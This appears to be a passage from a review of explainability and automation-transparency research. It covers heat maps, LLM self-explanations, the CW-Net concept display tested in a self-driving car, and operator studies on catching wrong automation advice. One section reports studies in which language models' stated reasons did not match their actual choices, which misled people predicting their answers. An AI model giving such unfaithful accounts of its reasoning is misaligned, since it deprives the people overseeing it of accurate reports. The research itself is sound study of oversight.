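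A heat map shows which parts of the input a network used but not how the network interpreted them. If a map highlights a shadow on the road, a driver still has to infer that the network may have mistaken it for an obstacle. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people make this kind of inference from accurate and inaccurate maps.

Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put a wiggly curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map was meant to mark the important stretch. The researchers shifted the map so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch, and gave each participant maps of only one accuracy.

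| Share of the map in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a map that was 70% right was almost useless. The difference between the top two rows could be chance. With perfect maps, some people did very well, but others still scored close to guessing. Some participants predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Everyone saw a map, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor maps were worse than no map.

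*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides some evidence that explanations can make people's predictions worse. One group saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the classifier, and they predicted it less accurately than people who saw no maps. Good maps do not help reliably either. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested several attribution methods on 1,150 people and found that their usefulness varied widely between three realistic scenarios. Operators therefore cannot assume that a map that helped with one task will help with another.

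### Weights, rules, examples and edits

Other kinds of explanation might suit people better than heat maps. Hase and Bansal compared five on their film-review and income models:

- LIME gives its weighted sum of words or facts.
- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as "the review contains this word".
- The prototype method shows the most similar of a set of typical cases, with the features that made it similar.
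- The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes.
- The composite explanation combines all four.

LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error 8.8) on the income records, but by only 1.0 on film reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6) when people predicted the effect of an edit, but not when they predicted new cases. No other effect was distinguishable from zero, including that of the composite, even though participants rated the composite among the best.

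Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation worked, so their two positive results are promising but need repeating.

One of their examples shows why an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model labelled a review positive, and Anchor's rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model's output became negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave people no basis for predicting the new output. LIME's explanation didn't help either, because it gave tiny weights to all the words that changed. After reading one of the explanations, only seven of 13 people predicted the new output correctly.

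An operator can easily make the same mistake. "The car brakes for anything it identifies as a pedestrian" gives a sufficient condition for braking, but a driver who hears it may wrongly conclude that the car brakes only for pedestrians.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which people may find easier to use than weights or maps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested such explanations on yes/no questions that require some reasoning. The human part of the study used explanations from GPT-4, which was already old by then.

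The researchers chose 50 questions and made seven variants of each. Language models wrote three of the variants freely. The other four each made a specific change: altering an assumption in the question, replacing a key term, changing a quantity word (such as "all" to "some"), or adding background facts. In the first phase, 28 volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and one of the variants, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the variant. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

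Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the two phases were independent samples, the margin of error would be about five points, so the increase could be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The largest gain, six points, was for variants with added background facts. The hardest variants altered an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if a country had a president instead of a king. People predicted 36% of these correctly without explanations and 40% with them. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that people were applying a rule that was wrong for these questions.

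One such rule is to assume that the model will repeat its first answer. Many participants wrote that they did this, and it works well when the variant is close to the original. Hong and Roth measured this anchoring in two language models given the same prediction task. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its explanation made both models 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to repeat that answer as their prediction on the freely written variants, but made almost no difference on variants that altered an assumption.

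The language models also gained far more accuracy than people did. Explanations raised the weaker model's score by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model predicted better without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The models had to judge whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so part of their gain may come from attempting more predictions. They agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of the yes/no predictions, which makes them poor substitutes for people in this task.

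### How an unfaithful explanation can help

An explanation that is wrong about why a model gave an answer can still improve people's predictions of the model. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, but the explanation lists low income as the reason. If most people in the rejected postcodes have low incomes, someone who predicts from income will usually be right. They will be wrong about a high-income applicant from a rejected postcode, and may never realise that the model is discriminating by postcode.

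Explanations also contain information about the task that would help with any competent model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this by having five language models predict the answers of 18 others, most of them on medical, business and personal records. Its measure is the share of possible improvement that an explanation achieves:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

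For example, a rise from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%. The models' own explanations produced normalised gains of between 11% and 37%. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The replacements kept roughly nine-tenths of the gain, even though the second model had no access to the first model's reasoning. The remaining tenth suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that another model could not provide, but most of the benefit did not depend on that information.

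A later experiment by Hong and Roth found a larger difference. The step-by-step reasoning of one Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, and of two other models' answers by 18 points on average. The experiment also tested feature attributions written as sentences. Naming the most influential sentence of a passage improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word hardly helped. The predictor was again a language model, and Poché and colleagues showed that such predictors can easily rely on solving the task themselves.

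Explanations mislead people who use them to predict a case in which the model's stated reason and its real reason lead to different choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a moral dilemma in which a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. Across the models, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after seeing between 5% and 15% of the explanations.

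A mismatch can occur even when the explanation is true, because a language model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats the same question, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. This randomness seems to account for less than half of the shortfall. For one of the 18 models, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations.

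An explanation can also mislead by including a true but irrelevant detail. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and thought this comparison was enough to predict GPT-4's answer about police officers. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive explanation can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

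### Ordinary outputs and failures

None of the experiments so far shows that an explanation helped people foresee failures, but a more recent one comes closer. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people with decision-making jobs predict hourly bike rentals with the help of an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so some of its graphs were implausible, including one that showed more rentals in very strong wind.

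Participants were warned that the model was imperfect and practised on 16 cases with feedback, half of them cases that it predicted badly. On new cases, their estimates were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They also identified where the model went wrong 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. However, everyone saw the graphs, so the same results could have come from the feedback, the warning or common sense about cycling in the wind.

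| Task | Effect on predicting ordinary outputs | Effect on foreseeing or correcting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | Better with two visible coefficients, worse with eight | Worse in three of four experiments, unless a message flagged the odd apartments |
| Questions about images | None detected | None detected, while practice with feedback added 13 points |
| Mislabelled images | Not tested | 8 to 10 points worse at naming the mistake |
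| Film reviews and incomes | Clear gains for LIME on incomes and for prototypes on edits | Not reported separately |
| GPT-4's yes/no answers | 2 points, possibly chance | Not reported separately for people |
| Bike rentals | No group without graphs | Better than guessing, but no group without graphs |

Schuff and colleagues cite another positive result, a study of stock-price predictions in which explanations helped people judge whether a classifier's outputs were correct.

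The apartment and bike experiments differed in whether people could see the flaw in the explanation itself. A graph that shows more cycling in a gale looks wrong, as did the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The apartment formula looked sensible, since more bathrooms usually do mean a higher price, but it didn't account for the number of bedrooms. People had to notice both this omission and an apartment where it mattered. Many failures of learned systems are probably of this kind. For example, someone who is correctly told that a detector recognises pedestrians by their legs still has to work out that it may miss people in long coats.

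The two experiments also differed in what people expected. The bike participants had a warning, feedback on known failures and over an hour to study the model, while nobody told the apartment participants to look for faults until the fourth experiment. Researchers could measure how much the explanation itself contributes by repeating the bike experiment with a group that gets the same warning and feedback but no graphs.

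## Concept explanations tested in a self-driving car

The experiments on apartment prices, images and text all took place on a screen, where a wrong prediction put nobody at risk. Kenny and colleagues, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional, tested explanations in a moving car and observed how the driver responded. They posted a first version in November 2024 and published a revised version in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. Their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), makes it possible to trace an explanation from the model's internals to a driver's action.

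### How the original planner chooses a path

The car's software works in three stages, and CW-Net explains only the second, the motion planner. Perception software first turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, including other road users, the map and the route. The planner then chooses a trajectory, the path the car should follow, and control software steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it.

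The planner is a neural network with four parts. If *s* is the description of the scene, they work as follows:

1. A scene encoder, *H*, turns *s* into a list of numbers, *h*, that summarises the scene.
2. A trajectory generator, *G*, proposes several candidate trajectories, τ₁, τ₂ and so on.
3. A second encoder, *E*, combines the summary with each candidate to give another list of numbers, *z*ᵢ = *E*(*h*, τᵢ).
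4. A reward layer, *R*, turns each list into a single score, *r*ᵢ = *R*(*z*ᵢ).

The car follows the candidate trajectory with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving with inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a reward function from people's behaviour. A high score therefore means that a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. An engineer can see that stopping scored higher than driving on, but cannot tell why from the numbers in *z*ᵢ.

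### Replacing the last layer

CW-Net borrows the design of the concept bottleneck models that identify birds from scores for features such as a curved beak. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* applies this idea to driving, with a model that learns a layer of understandable concepts and the commands for controlling the vehicle together. CW-Net instead adds a bottleneck to a planner that already works. Kenny and colleagues removed the reward layer *R* and put two new layers in its place:

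*c*ᵢ = *C*(*z*ᵢ)

*r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*c*ᵢ)

The concept classifier, *C*, gives each candidate trajectory a score for each concept, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". The new reward layer, *R*′, calculates the trajectory's overall score using only these concept scores. The car again follows the candidate with the highest overall score.

*H*, *G* and *E* are frozen during training, so their parameters do not change. The concept classifier learns from scenes labelled by type of situation. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

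The new reward layer learns to choose the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen. If the original chose candidate *b*, the standard form of the penalty for this kind of training (cross-entropy) is

penalty = −ln( exp(*r*′_b) ÷ sum of exp(*r*′ᵢ) over all candidates)

Suppose CW-Net gives three candidates scores of 2, 1 and 0. The penalty is 0.41 if the original planner also chose the first, but 1.41 if it chose the second. Training adjusts the new layers to reduce these penalties, so CW-Net learns to copy the planner, including its mistakes, which is useful when the aim is to explain them.

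### What causal faithfulness covers

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept scores alone determine which candidate trajectory the network chooses. Rudin's objection to explanations from a second model that only approximates the first does not apply here, because the same network produces the explanation and chooses the trajectory. An engineer could test the claim by changing one concept score, recalculating *r*′ and checking whether the network chooses a different trajectory.

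The guarantee doesn't extend to the parts before the concept layer. If the generator never proposes a path around a parked van, no concept score can explain why the car did not take it. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not why the scene resembles them. Their earlier system compared each scene with specific examples, and they suggest combining the two.

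The car's display also left out part of the calculation. It showed the winning trajectory's concept scores as percentages, but the choice depends on how that trajectory compares with the other candidates. In this made-up example, the reward layer doubles the first concept score and adds the second.

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
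| Stop | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Drive on | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The car stops, and the driver sees 70% and 40%. Closeness to another vehicle did not affect the choice, because it added the same amount to both candidates. The driver cannot tell this from the percentages.

### Good driving from poor concept scores

Kenny and colleagues first compared the two planners in simulation on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. CW-Net's results differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure. Concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy, but the loss here was small, likely in part because CW-Net only has to rank trajectories that the original generator has already proposed. The two planners could still differ greatly in rare scenes, since the results are averages.

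The concept scores were much less accurate. In the 2024 version, mean accuracy was 54%, with a precision (the share of positive classifications that are correct) of 23% and a recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds) of 77%. For every 100 scenes with a stopped vehicle, a classifier with exactly these average rates would identify 77 and also report a stopped vehicle in about 258 scenes without one. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the validation results for the published version also contain classification errors.

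The car drives about as well as before, even though its choices depend entirely on the concept scores and most of the positive classifications are false. The reward layer may be relying on differences between candidates' scores, which can be informative even if all the scores are too high. Alternatively, the scores may carry information that their names do not describe, as Saralajew and colleagues found when scores for a bird's wing relied on its head. "Approaching stopped vehicle" might then partly function as a general signal to slow down. Driving results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The faithfulness guarantee applies only to the score that determines the choice, so the score's label can still mislead a driver.

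### Stopping near parked cars

The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver drove the car by hand between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each test and took over if the car drove unsafely. An engineer and a researcher were also in the car. A screen showed a map of detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages. Tomov (2026), a member of the team, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that they used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. Surprises were therefore probably easier to find than in a finished product.

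In one place, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. To test this, the driver manually steered the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving on again. The probability fell and the car began to move.

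Moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, so this check does not isolate the effect of the parked cars. Kenny and colleagues also compared the concept's probability with the car's speed across their tests, and found a probability threshold that accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this test.

The test also used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the original planner and does not determine the trajectory, so the guarantee of causal faithfulness does not apply. The concept may have correlated with the cause of the stop without being part of that cause, and Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies here too. The explanation was still useful, because it led the driver to a manoeuvre that got the car moving.

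### Phantom braking beside a traffic cone

Elsewhere on the course, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The probability of "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle in front of it. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, and the probability rose similarly.

Kenny and colleagues aligned the two runs in time and measured how closely they matched. The distance between them was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Random events are a weak comparison, since any two gentle stops may look alike next to them, but the car's second stop at the same spot is good evidence that it did not need the cone to stop.

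Removing the cone shows that the driver's first belief was wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that the stopped-vehicle concept was right, because the result would be the same if the car had braked for a crack in the road. The evidence for the concept is the network's design and the rise in the concept's score before each stop. A more direct test would be to replay the scene with that score set to zero and see whether the planner still chose to stop.

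The display accurately reflected the planner's reasoning, even though it was wrong about the road. It therefore revealed more about the cause than the public record does for Tesla's phantom braking, which NHTSA investigated without establishing a cause. But CW-Net identified only the last step before the decision, and it remained unknown why an empty stretch of road resembled one with a stopped vehicle.

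Kenny and colleagues describe a change in what the driver believed in this case, but they do not describe any change in how the driver drove. The explanation mainly benefited the engineers. Tomov writes that it helped the researchers understand the fault and eventually fix it.

### The cyclist missing from the plan

In the third test, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, and the driver assumed it had taken the cyclist into account. Yet the probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%.

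The driver gradually noticed this and became more cautious. In the first round of tests, the driver approached from far back and switched on self-driving at speed. In the second, the driver started from a standstill closer to the cyclist, so the car was moving more slowly.

The driver's extra caution was justified. The team later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but that the planner had no input features for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

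The driver's original prediction, that the car would stop, had been correct every time, so the driver would have scored perfectly on a forward-simulation test. But the driver was wrong about why the car stopped, which mattered because the driver was unknowingly relying on a backup that, according to MIT News, acted when the car got too close. Of the three road tests, this one comes closest to showing that an explanation can help an operator anticipate a failure that has not yet happened.

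The display did not show what had stopped the car, because the backup was outside the planner. A low cyclist reading could have meant that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, or that it was responding to the cyclist under another label, such as "Close to another vehicle". Slowing down was sensible and had little downside in either case, so the driver did not need to know which was true, but an engineer repairing the planner did, and could not tell from the percentage alone. The conclusion of the 2024 version suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training method was ineffective. Recording more scenes with cyclists would not help if the planner has no inputs for them.

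The driver might also have slowed down without the explanation. The slower approaches came in a second round, after more practice and with a researcher in the car. Kenny and colleagues attribute the change to the explanation, which is plausible given the reading, but no comparison driver repeated the test without the display.

### Online studies

The 2024 version tested the explanations on 120 people online, using simulations of the three situations. One group read the CW-Net explanation for each situation, and the other read a generic explanation. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net explanations and 5.46 with generic ones.

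The difference is large, at 1.58 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the CW-Net group would agree less with the mistaken belief than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 87% of the time.

People who see an explanation that points to a stopped vehicle will be less inclined to blame a cone, and they would probably react the same way to a convincing but false explanation. The ratings show that people accepted the explanations, but evidence that they were right to do so has to come from the road tests. The ratings also did not require anyone to predict what the car would do somewhere else.

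The *Nature* version measures prediction more directly. The Rundown describes one online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situation awareness with 99 participants, after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, which is a demanding comparison because speed and steering are good clues to what a car will do next. Explanations improved predictions of the car's behaviour, and in the larger study the improvement extended to surprising events.

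This is better evidence than most of the earlier screen experiments, which rarely found any benefit in unusual cases. But a surprising event is not necessarily a failure, since a car can surprise someone by braking for a real hazard that the person has not seen. The larger study also used recordings that the team made on public roads in Las Vegas while a person was driving, so its participants were not supervising a self-driving car in traffic and had no controls to operate. It tested whether explanations improve predictions but did not test whether people would act on those predictions in time.

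### From a corrected belief to a new failure

Only the road tests connect an explanation to something a driver did, and they are a small sample. Kenny and colleagues chose the three situations they reported because the explanations had helped in them, so the tests cannot show how often the display would be uninformative or misleading. With a precision of 23%, misleading explanations could be common. A driver might repeatedly see "Approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road without the car braking, and learn to ignore the message.

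Giving up a wrong belief is also easier than foreseeing a new failure. After the cone test, the driver knew that the car would stop at that spot with or without a cone, but they would have learned most of this by watching it stop there repeatedly. To anticipate the next phantom stop, the driver would need to know which other empty stretches of road the planner would treat as having a stopped vehicle, and the concept does not identify them. Researchers could test whether the explanations help with this by taking drivers to unfamiliar places and asking them, before the car sets off, where it will brake. If drivers who had used the display did better than drivers who had only watched the car, they would have learned something general about its failures from the explanations.

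Unlike the phantom stop, the cyclist test taught a lesson that applies to other situations. A driver who has learned that the planner does not respond to cyclists can expect trouble near any cyclist. The explanation revealed a missing ability with an obvious trigger, whereas nobody could identify what triggered the phantom stop. Concept displays may therefore be most useful for finding things that a system fails to take into account, provided that the list of concepts includes them. Without "Close to cyclist" on the list, the driver would have had no low reading to notice.

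According to The Rundown, the team's project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner. The team adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that displays in production cars must not distract them. The Rundown also notes that the work has not shown whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

The concept scores and the choice of trajectory come from the same calculation, so to anticipate braking, the driver must read the display in the time the car takes to carry out its plan. At 30 mph, a car travels about 27 metres in the two seconds its driver spends reading a percentage. A driver who first meets the planner's blind spot in traffic may still be reading when the car brakes, whereas one who learned about it during a test can use that knowledge on the next approach, as the safety driver did with the cyclist.

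## Transparent displays for operators working in real time

An operator who knows a system's weak points still has to recognise when the system is approaching one. While the system runs, the operator compares its behaviour with what they expected. If a ship on automatic steering turns when the navigator expected it to hold its course, either the navigator has missed something in the water or the system has made a mistake. Finding out which is true improves the navigator's mental model of the system, so the next turn may be less surprising.

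Automation transparency is the design of displays that show an operator what an automated system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can expect trouble if someone has compromised the sensors, instead of having to learn where the robot fails from its mistakes.

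### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. If *h*(*x*) is the system's output for an input *x*, the error boundary is a function

*f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = true if the output is right, false if it is wrong.

The error boundary differs from the system's decision boundary, which separates one output from another. A pedestrian detector's decision boundary separates images in which it reports a person from those in which it does not, while its error boundary separates images in which its report is correct from those in which it is wrong.

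The operator's mental model includes their own version of *f*. When it differs from the actual *f*, the operator either trusts a wrong output or overrides a right one.

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how people learn an error boundary. Workers on a virtual assembly line decided whether each object was defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so the only way to do well was to learn when Marvin failed. Workers saw the result after every object.

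One worker faced a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override Marvin on those too, and later made another mistake on a red one. The worker concluded that colour did not matter only after that mistake. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

Workers earned more when the boundary was simple. They did better if Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

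The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group but was always right about objects outside it, and workers still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else, and the share of workers choosing the best action stayed close to half.

The payments may partly explain that last result. Accepting advice is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 4 cents equals 0.2 × 16 cents. Outside the problem group, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its advice earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there, and workers had little reason to learn the difference. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition to exclude people who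 were not trying, but this may have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

A boundary can look inconsistent to an operator even if the system follows a fixed rule. A car might brake for shadows only when the sun is below a certain angle and the road is wet. A driver who notices only the shadows will see the car brake for some and not others. A display that shows the other conditions could let the driver learn the boundary.

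### Updates that move the boundary

A software update can make this learning obsolete. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they found that people could perform worse after an update to a more accurate model if the new model made mistakes in cases where the old one had been right.

The game's payments show how this can happen. Suppose the old Marvin is wrong about 100 of 1,000 objects, all of them small circles. A worker who knows this overrides Marvin on the small circles, accepts the other 900 recommendations and earns $36. An update then fixes the small circles but makes Marvin wrong about 50 large squares, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If the worker still overrides only the small circles, 50 of the 900 accepted recommendations are wrong and earnings fall to $26. Once the worker learns to override only the large squares, earnings rise to $38.

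Bansal and colleagues recommend measuring the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 850 out of 900, or 94%. They suggest training new versions to keep this share high, even if that makes them slightly less accurate. Telling operators of a car or a ship which failures are new would also help, if the developer knows.

### Three levels of transparency

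In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information on a display into three levels based on the three levels of situation awareness. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system detects a ferry approaching from the right.

| Level | What the display might show | A mistake the navigator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current action and goal | The ship is turning 20° to the right to pass behind the ferry | A nearer boat is the greater danger |
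| 2. Reasons | The ferry is on a collision course, and the water to the left is too shallow | A fishing boat outside the window is not among the vessels considered |
| 3. Projected outcome | The ship will pass 0.8 nautical miles behind the ferry in nine minutes | The ferry is slowing down, so the gap will be smaller |

A second-level display normally includes the first level's information, and a third-level display includes the information from both lower levels. The concept percentages that CW-Net showed the safety driver belong to the second level.

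None of the levels directly shows the error boundary. A projected outcome is what the system expects to happen, so the missing boat that makes the turn dangerous also makes the projection wrong. The navigator can find the mistake only by comparing the display with something else, such as the view from the bridge. This takes time, and the navigator needs a reason to do it.

### Understanding and workload

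Experienced navigators seem to understand a system that avoids collisions and groundings better when it shows more information. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 experienced navigators to interpret the system's information in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which varied how much it showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

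More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to follow, but with transparency it did not reduce their comprehension of the system's reasoning. However, when the display included that reasoning, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in time-critical uses. The experiment measured how well navigators understood the system. This understanding is a step towards catching a wrong decision, but the results do not show that navigators would catch one.

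An earlier systematic review, also led by van de Merwe, found a similar pattern in 17 controlled experiments. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, although results varied between tasks and displays. Bhaskara had found that showing a system's reasoning generally improved performance in five early studies, but that adding still more information made it worse in some of them. This resembles the apartment experiments, where seeing all the coefficients may have overloaded people with information.

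Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, list studies in which transparency lowered workload, raised it or made little difference. They propose a way to decide how much an explanation should include, by choosing the explanation *Z* that maximises

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β × *I*(*X*; *Z*)

*X* is the full set of details and *Y* is what the person needs to predict. The first term measures how much information *Z* gives about *Y*, and the second measures how much detail *Z* keeps from *X*. A larger β gives a simpler explanation, which groups together details that lead to similar outcomes. In experiments with two simple tasks, more complex explanations were associated with higher workload, and explanations that allowed more accurate predictions were associated with better understanding on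 at least one measure.

An explanation that is efficient on average could still leave out the trigger of a rare failure. Both terms in this method are averages over all cases, so a detail that matters once in a thousand hours adds almost nothing to the first term.

### A contrary result from army pilots

The strongest recent argument against transparent displays comes from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, do four jobs at once on a computer: watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks. When the estimated workload got too high, the automation either offered to take over a job or took it over without asking. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload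 and the thresholds that triggered the automation. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with every combination of automation type and display.

The report concludes that the panel raised pilots' workload and weakened their multitasking, monitoring and ability to predict what would happen next. It recommends hiding such information by default and letting pilots choose when to hand over a job. The workload finding comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, but the averages for several individual measures suggest that the panel lowered workload.

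| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Self-rated workload during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

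These figures are averages across the sessions with voluntary and forced handovers. Pilots' workload ratings hardly changed. With the panel, multitasking and projection were much better, and only comprehension was clearly worse.

A likely source of the confusion is the minus sign that Vogl and colleagues put in front of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Their method of combining the measures also produces scores whose direction is arbitrary, so someone has to check the direction against the original data. The table may be wrong and the text right. Until the laboratory resolves this, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload.

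The automation in this study was designed to make mistakes. It performed most tasks at about 80% of a perfect score, and pilots could hear static when it chose a wrong radio channel. But the study did not measure whether pilots caught these mistakes. One of its projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with foreseeing a failure.

### Catching wrong advice

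Two experiments on unmanned vehicles measured more directly what people do when automation is wrong. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose which vehicle to send on a mission, with help from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. They could pay to check its advice with a calculator. Some decisions carried a larger financial risk than others.

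Transparency made people check the advice less often and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions, but it did not make decisions more accurate. Higher stakes made people check more and reject more of the wrong advice. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time and money without making decisions less accurate. That is reasonable while the aid's reliability stays the same, but if the aid gets worse, operators who check less will take longer to notice.

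Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a similar task with 200 missions. An aid called the Recommender advised which of two vehicles was better and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the missions, participants saw only how the aid weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw its calculations and the projected results, so the display covered all three SAT levels.

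The fuller display made many of the aid's mistakes visible. For example, when the Recommender overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed a rain symbol but the graph of the Recommender's calculation did not. Participants had up to 25 seconds to notice the discrepancy.

With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the aid's correct advice, an improvement of 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject detectably more of the wrong advice.

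Other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite help explain this. In one, by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew in advance how reliable the aid was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one, possibly because they did not closely examine the reasons of an aid they trusted. In another, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. A display of reasons therefore seems most useful to an operator who already suspects a problem.

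Designers can try to prompt that suspicion by having the system report how confident it is. About half the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident, meaning 90% likely to be right, or "somewhat" confident, meaning 60%. The two labels were equally common, so roughly 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations were among the 100 with the lower label. These participants could have found most of the errors by closely examining only that half of the missions.

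The confidence labels produced no overall benefit. When the labels showed lower confidence, participants rejected more of the aid's advice, both correct and wrong. They did not get better at telling the two apart, even with the fuller display.

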